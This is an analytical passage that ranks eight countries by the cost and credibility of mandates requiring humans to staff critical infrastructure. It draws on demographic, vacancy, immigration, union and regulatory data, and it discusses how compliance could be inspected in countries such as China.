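No published ranking compares countries on human-operation mandates, so the scores below are new and rest partly on judgment. The closest existing index is Mercer and MMC Insights' *The Aging and Automation Resilience Index*, released in September 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Asia least prepared vs aging, automation threats as Singapore leads in region* (2019). It ranked South Korea last of 20 countries, just behind Italy, China and Japan, with the United States eighth and Germany ninth. But it measures how well older workers would cope with aging and automation, and a third of the score is for pensions, which have little to do with whether a country can staff a power plant.

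A mandate's cost to a country depends on how many workers the country will lose, how hard it is to hire now, whether employers can recruit abroad, and whether the country's exporters compete with automated rivals.

| Country | Working-age population, 2025–2050 | Vacancies | Unemployment | Immigrants, share of population | Goods exports, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −26% | 119 per 100 job seekers | 2.4% | 3% | 18% |
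| South Korea | −33% | about 40 per 100 job seekers | 2.7% | 5% | 37% |
| China | −24% | no comparable figure | about 5% | 0.1% | 19% |
| Germany | −17% | 2.4% of jobs | 4.0% | 20% | 36% |
| Italy | −27% | 1.5% of jobs | 5.8% | 11% | 28% |
| Poland | −24% | 0.8% of jobs | 3.4% | about 6% | 42% |
| United States | +4% | 4.6% of jobs | 4.0% | 15% | 7% |
| India | +13% | no comparable figure | about 5% | 0.3% | 11% |

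The vacancy figures for Japan and South Korea measure different things. Japan's ratio, from Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026), compares openings with job seekers. South Korea's 2025 ratio comes from its state job service and covers only the employers and applicants who use it. South Korea's low unemployment, 2.7 percent in June according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *日本9月失业率为2.4%，前值2.50%* (2026), suggests a tighter labor market than that ratio does.

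The other figures are unfilled jobs as a share of all jobs. Eurostat's *Euro area job vacancy rate at 2.1%* (2026) gives them for the second quarter, though Italy's covers only part of the economy. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the U.S. rate reached 4.6 percent in October, the highest since May 2024. Finance and professional services led the openings, so the office workers whom AI might displace still have other jobs open to them.

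Americans change jobs more often than Germans, which leaves more posts briefly empty even without a shortage. Comparing openings with the number of unemployed people partly corrects for this. The United States has roughly 110 openings per 100 unemployed people, Germany about 60 and Poland about 17. The Polish figure is based on 98,700 vacancies (GUS, *The demand for labour in the Quarter 2 of 2026*) and 598,000 unemployed people (Eurostat, *Euro area unemployment at 6.4%*, 2026).

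Poland's figure is low, but the OECD expects the country, like Italy, Japan and South Korea, to lose more than 30 percent of its people aged 20 to 64 over 40 years, according to Pension Policy International's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems*.

The countries differ more clearly in immigration. In 2024 the United States had more than 52 million immigrants and Germany had 16.8 million, according to the Migration Policy Institute. China has almost none for its size. The United Nations expects China to have a net loss of about 204,000 migrants a year until 2060 and Germany to have a net gain of 148,000 a year, according to figures published by bpb, Germany's civic education agency. Germany's gain would be well under half of the 400,000 a year that its employment researchers say it needs.

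Each factor gets a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most costly. Population decline counts for 40 percent of the total and the other factors for 20 percent each.

| Country | Population decline | Hiring difficulty | Closed to immigration | Exposed exports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| China | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Poland | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
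| Germany | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Italy | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| United States | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.8 |

A population loss of more than 30 percent scores 5, 20 to 30 percent scores 4, and 10 to 20 percent scores 3, while growth scores 1. Export scores are based on exports as a share of GDP, minus a point for Italy, Poland and India, which export relatively less machinery, electronics and vehicles. The scores for hiring and immigration are judgments. India gets a 5 for immigration because few foreigners work there, but it has so many young people that it hardly needs them, so its real cost is probably lower than 1.8.

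### Measuring credibility

Credibility depends on a country's record with staffing rules, how independent its regulators are, how strong its unions are, and whether outsiders can check compliance. A score of 5 is the most credible, and the record counts for 40 percent of the score.

| Country | Record | Regulators | Unions | Outside checks | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |
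| United States | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Italy | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Poland | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Japan | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| China | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The United States has the best record because its requirement for two-person train crews survived in court and its nuclear staffing table has lasted since 1983. It loses a point for opening its roads to driverless trucks and trying to stop certifying signal workers. Japan scores 2 because it rewrote thousands of provisions in about three years, but kept the requirement to appoint an electrical engineer. South Korea ended dockworkers' control of hiring at several piers in Busan and is now paying for factories without workers.

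Italy, Poland and India have not faced a comparable test, so they get the middle score. The limited evidence is mixed. In 2020 Italy protected dockworkers by restricting shipping companies' use of their own crews to load and unload cargo. In 2021 Poland's government agreed with miners' unions to phase out coal mines by 2049. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has repeatedly refused to allow driverless cars because they would put drivers out of work. But since November 2025, Indian factories with up to 300 workers can lay people off without government permission, up from a limit of 100.

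EU law requires member states to keep their energy regulators independent. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that Germany had given its regulator too little freedom, and Germany changed its law. Poland scores lower than Germany and Italy because its government spent years pressuring courts and public bodies. American regulators have become less independent, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry both writes the rules on electrical engineers and promotes robots.

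Union membership is a poor guide to union strength. *Trade union density rates* (2026), from Japan's labor research institute, JILPT, reports that 30.2 percent of employees in Italy belonged to unions in 2024, compared with 16.1 percent in Japan, 14.1 percent in Germany, 13.0 percent in South Korea and 9.9 percent in the United States. In France only 10.1 percent belonged to unions in 2019, yet Paris transit workers closed most of the metro that year. According to JILPT's *Trade Union, Industrial Relations and Occupational Accidents* (2026), the United States lost 3.36 million working days to disputes in 2024 and Germany lost 473,000. The United States lost about twice as many days per employee, although definitions differ. Japan scores lower on union strength than its membership would suggest because most of its unions belong to a single company and rarely strike.

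Outsiders can check whether a rule is being followed if reporters, courts and independent unions are free to expose violations. Germany gets an extra point because its works councils have a legal right to information about staffing. India has a free press, but too few labor inspectors for its many small employers.

### Changing the weights

A one-point mistake in a factor that counts for 40 percent changes a country's total by 0.4, so smaller gaps between countries mean little. The next table ranks countries by cost when a different factor counts for 40 percent. An equals sign marks a tie.

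| Factor with double weight | Order, most costly first |
|---|---|
| Population decline | South Korea, Japan, China, Poland, Germany = Italy, United States, India |
| Hiring difficulty | Japan, South Korea, China = Germany, Poland, Italy, United States, India |
| Immigration | South Korea, Japan, China, Poland, Germany = Italy, India, United States |
| Exports | South Korea, Japan, Germany, China = Poland, Italy, United States, India |
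| None | South Korea, Japan, China, Germany = Poland, Italy, United States, India |

South Korea and Japan always rank in the top two, and the United States and India in the bottom two. Germany's rank changes most, rising from joint fifth to third when exports count double.

The scores depend more on the choice of date than on the weights. JILPT's *Working age population, 15-64 years old* (2026), which reproduces the UN projections, implies that Germany will lose 7.3 percent of its working-age population between 2023 and 2030, more than South Korea (6.9), Italy (6.3) or Japan (4.4). China will lose only 1.1 percent, because most of its decline comes later. If the scores reflected losses by 2030, Germany might get a 5 for population and China a 2, which would raise Germany's cost score to 4.0 and lower China's to 2.8. These earlier figures matter more to anyone who shares Cotra's view that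 AI may no longer need people within ten years.

The credibility ranking is more stable. Germany stays first and China last whichever factor counts double. If the record gets no extra weight, Italy ranks above the United States and South Korea ties with Poland, or passes it if unions count double. The United States would tie with Germany only if the record made up half of the score. Italy's position is less certain because its record score is mostly a guess. A record score of 2 would lower its total from 3.6 to 3.2.

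Population decline mostly predicts how costly a mandate would be, but not how credible. Italy's workforce will shrink by more than a quarter, yet Italy scores well on credibility because of its unions and regulators. India's workforce will grow, but its credibility score is no higher than Japan's. Only South Korea, Japan and China have a cost score of at least 3.6 and a credibility score of 3.0 or less.

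### Would scarce workers defend their posts?

A labor shortage might make mandates more credible, because workers have more bargaining power when employers cannot replace them. Japanese unions won an average raise of 5.08 percent in 2026, the third year in a row above 5 percent, according to JILAF's *Economic and Labor Situation in Japan, May 2026*. But real wages have only recently begun to rise, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm.

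But those unions bargained for money and did not win control over staffing. American railroad workers also got a large raise after the shortage of 2021 and 2022, but a regulator issued their two-person rule. Labor shortages have not rebuilt unions either. Between 2000 and 2024, the share of employees in unions fell from 21.5 to 16.1 percent in Japan and from 22.0 to 14.1 percent in Germany. It rose slightly in South Korea, from 12.0 to 13.0 percent.

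A worker with other offers can also leave instead of fighting. Xinhua reported that 710,000 of Japan's 1.7 million unemployed people in October had quit voluntarily, probably to look for better conditions. Someone who quits a control room for a better job has used their bargaining power, but leaves the post empty and the mandate harder to keep. Giving Japan and South Korea an extra point for unions would raise their credibility scores to only 2.8 and 3.2.

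### Does anyone lose a job?

Automation should meet less resistance where it replaces people who are retiring anyway. That would make mandates in aging countries even less credible than they appear in the table, because few people would defend them. Hamburg and India both fit this argument. Hamburg's dockworkers accepted automation in return for a promise of no layoffs, while an Indian minister blocks driverless cars because so many people there drive for a living.

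South Korea is an exception because Hyundai's workers struck over humanoid robots even though the country has the steepest population decline on the list. A national labor shortage does little to reassure workers who would have to leave well-paid factory jobs for badly paid ones.

Older workers have particular reason to worry about automation. Mercer and MMC Insights estimated that machines could do 76 percent of the tasks in older workers' jobs in China, 63 percent in South Korea and 59 percent in Japan, compared with 52 percent in the United States. The method predates modern AI, but the report also cites OECD research that older people have more trouble finding a new job. Resistance to automation therefore depends on who would lose a good job and what else they could do, and population figures don't show either. Control-room operators are well paid and hard to retrain, so they might resist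 even in a country short of truck drivers.

### Exempting a few critical posts

The best argument against the cost ranking is that a government can promote automation almost everywhere and still reserve a few critical posts for people. If control-room staffing is proportional to electricity generation, as in the earlier estimate for Japan, South Korea would need about 6,000 staff and Germany about 5,000, at most about 0.02 percent of either country's labor force. With so few posts to fill, population decline barely matters, and all eight countries could meet the requirement.

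A rule that costs little is also easier to keep, because the government gains little by breaking it. Japan kept a few requirements for human presence because officials gave a specific reason for them, and an exemption for grid control rooms could survive in the same way.

But the narrowest mandate, which is the cheapest, gives the least protection, so the ranking of countries by cost still matters for a government that wants to include repair crews, transport and supply chains. Narrowing the mandate also leaves the ranking by credibility largely unchanged, since outsiders still have to trust that the few remaining human posts are genuine.

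### China can order staffing but cannot easily prove it

China could probably staff a mandate more easily than its cost score suggests. The state owns the grid companies and most large power plants, and the Communist Party chooses their leaders. By the same estimate, China's control rooms would need about 100,000 people, less than a tenth of State Grid's workforce.

The party kept a costly rule limiting most urban families to one child from around 1980 until 2015, despite years of warnings from demographers about aging. But in December 2022 it dropped most of its strict Covid controls within weeks. No court or opposition party could have prevented either decision, so a foreign government has little basis for predicting how long a staffing rule would last.

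Checking whether China was obeying the rule would be harder still. Its unions are not independent, and reporters cannot investigate freely. In August 2023 the government stopped publishing youth unemployment figures after they reached a record 21.3 percent, and resumed months later with a method that left out students. That year police also raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that investigates companies for investors. A government that treats such work as a security risk is unlikely to let foreigners inspect its grid control rooms.

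Staff lists and video would be weak evidence that people run a plant, because operators could sit at their desks while software ran it. Inspectors would need to arrive without warning, disconnect the plant from outside networks and watch the staff stop and restart equipment by hand. Even that would show only that the staff could run the plant, and it would also teach the inspectors how to sabotage it. China and the United States would therefore each have reason to keep the other's inspectors out.

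If Americans believe that China is secretly automating, even if it isn't, they will be less willing to pay for human operators at home.

Rivals have accepted close inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty banning some nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Missiles are large, so inspectors could check for them at the gate. Inspectors at the gate of a power plant could count the operators arriving for each shift, but they would have to go inside to find out whether those operators were controlling the turbines.
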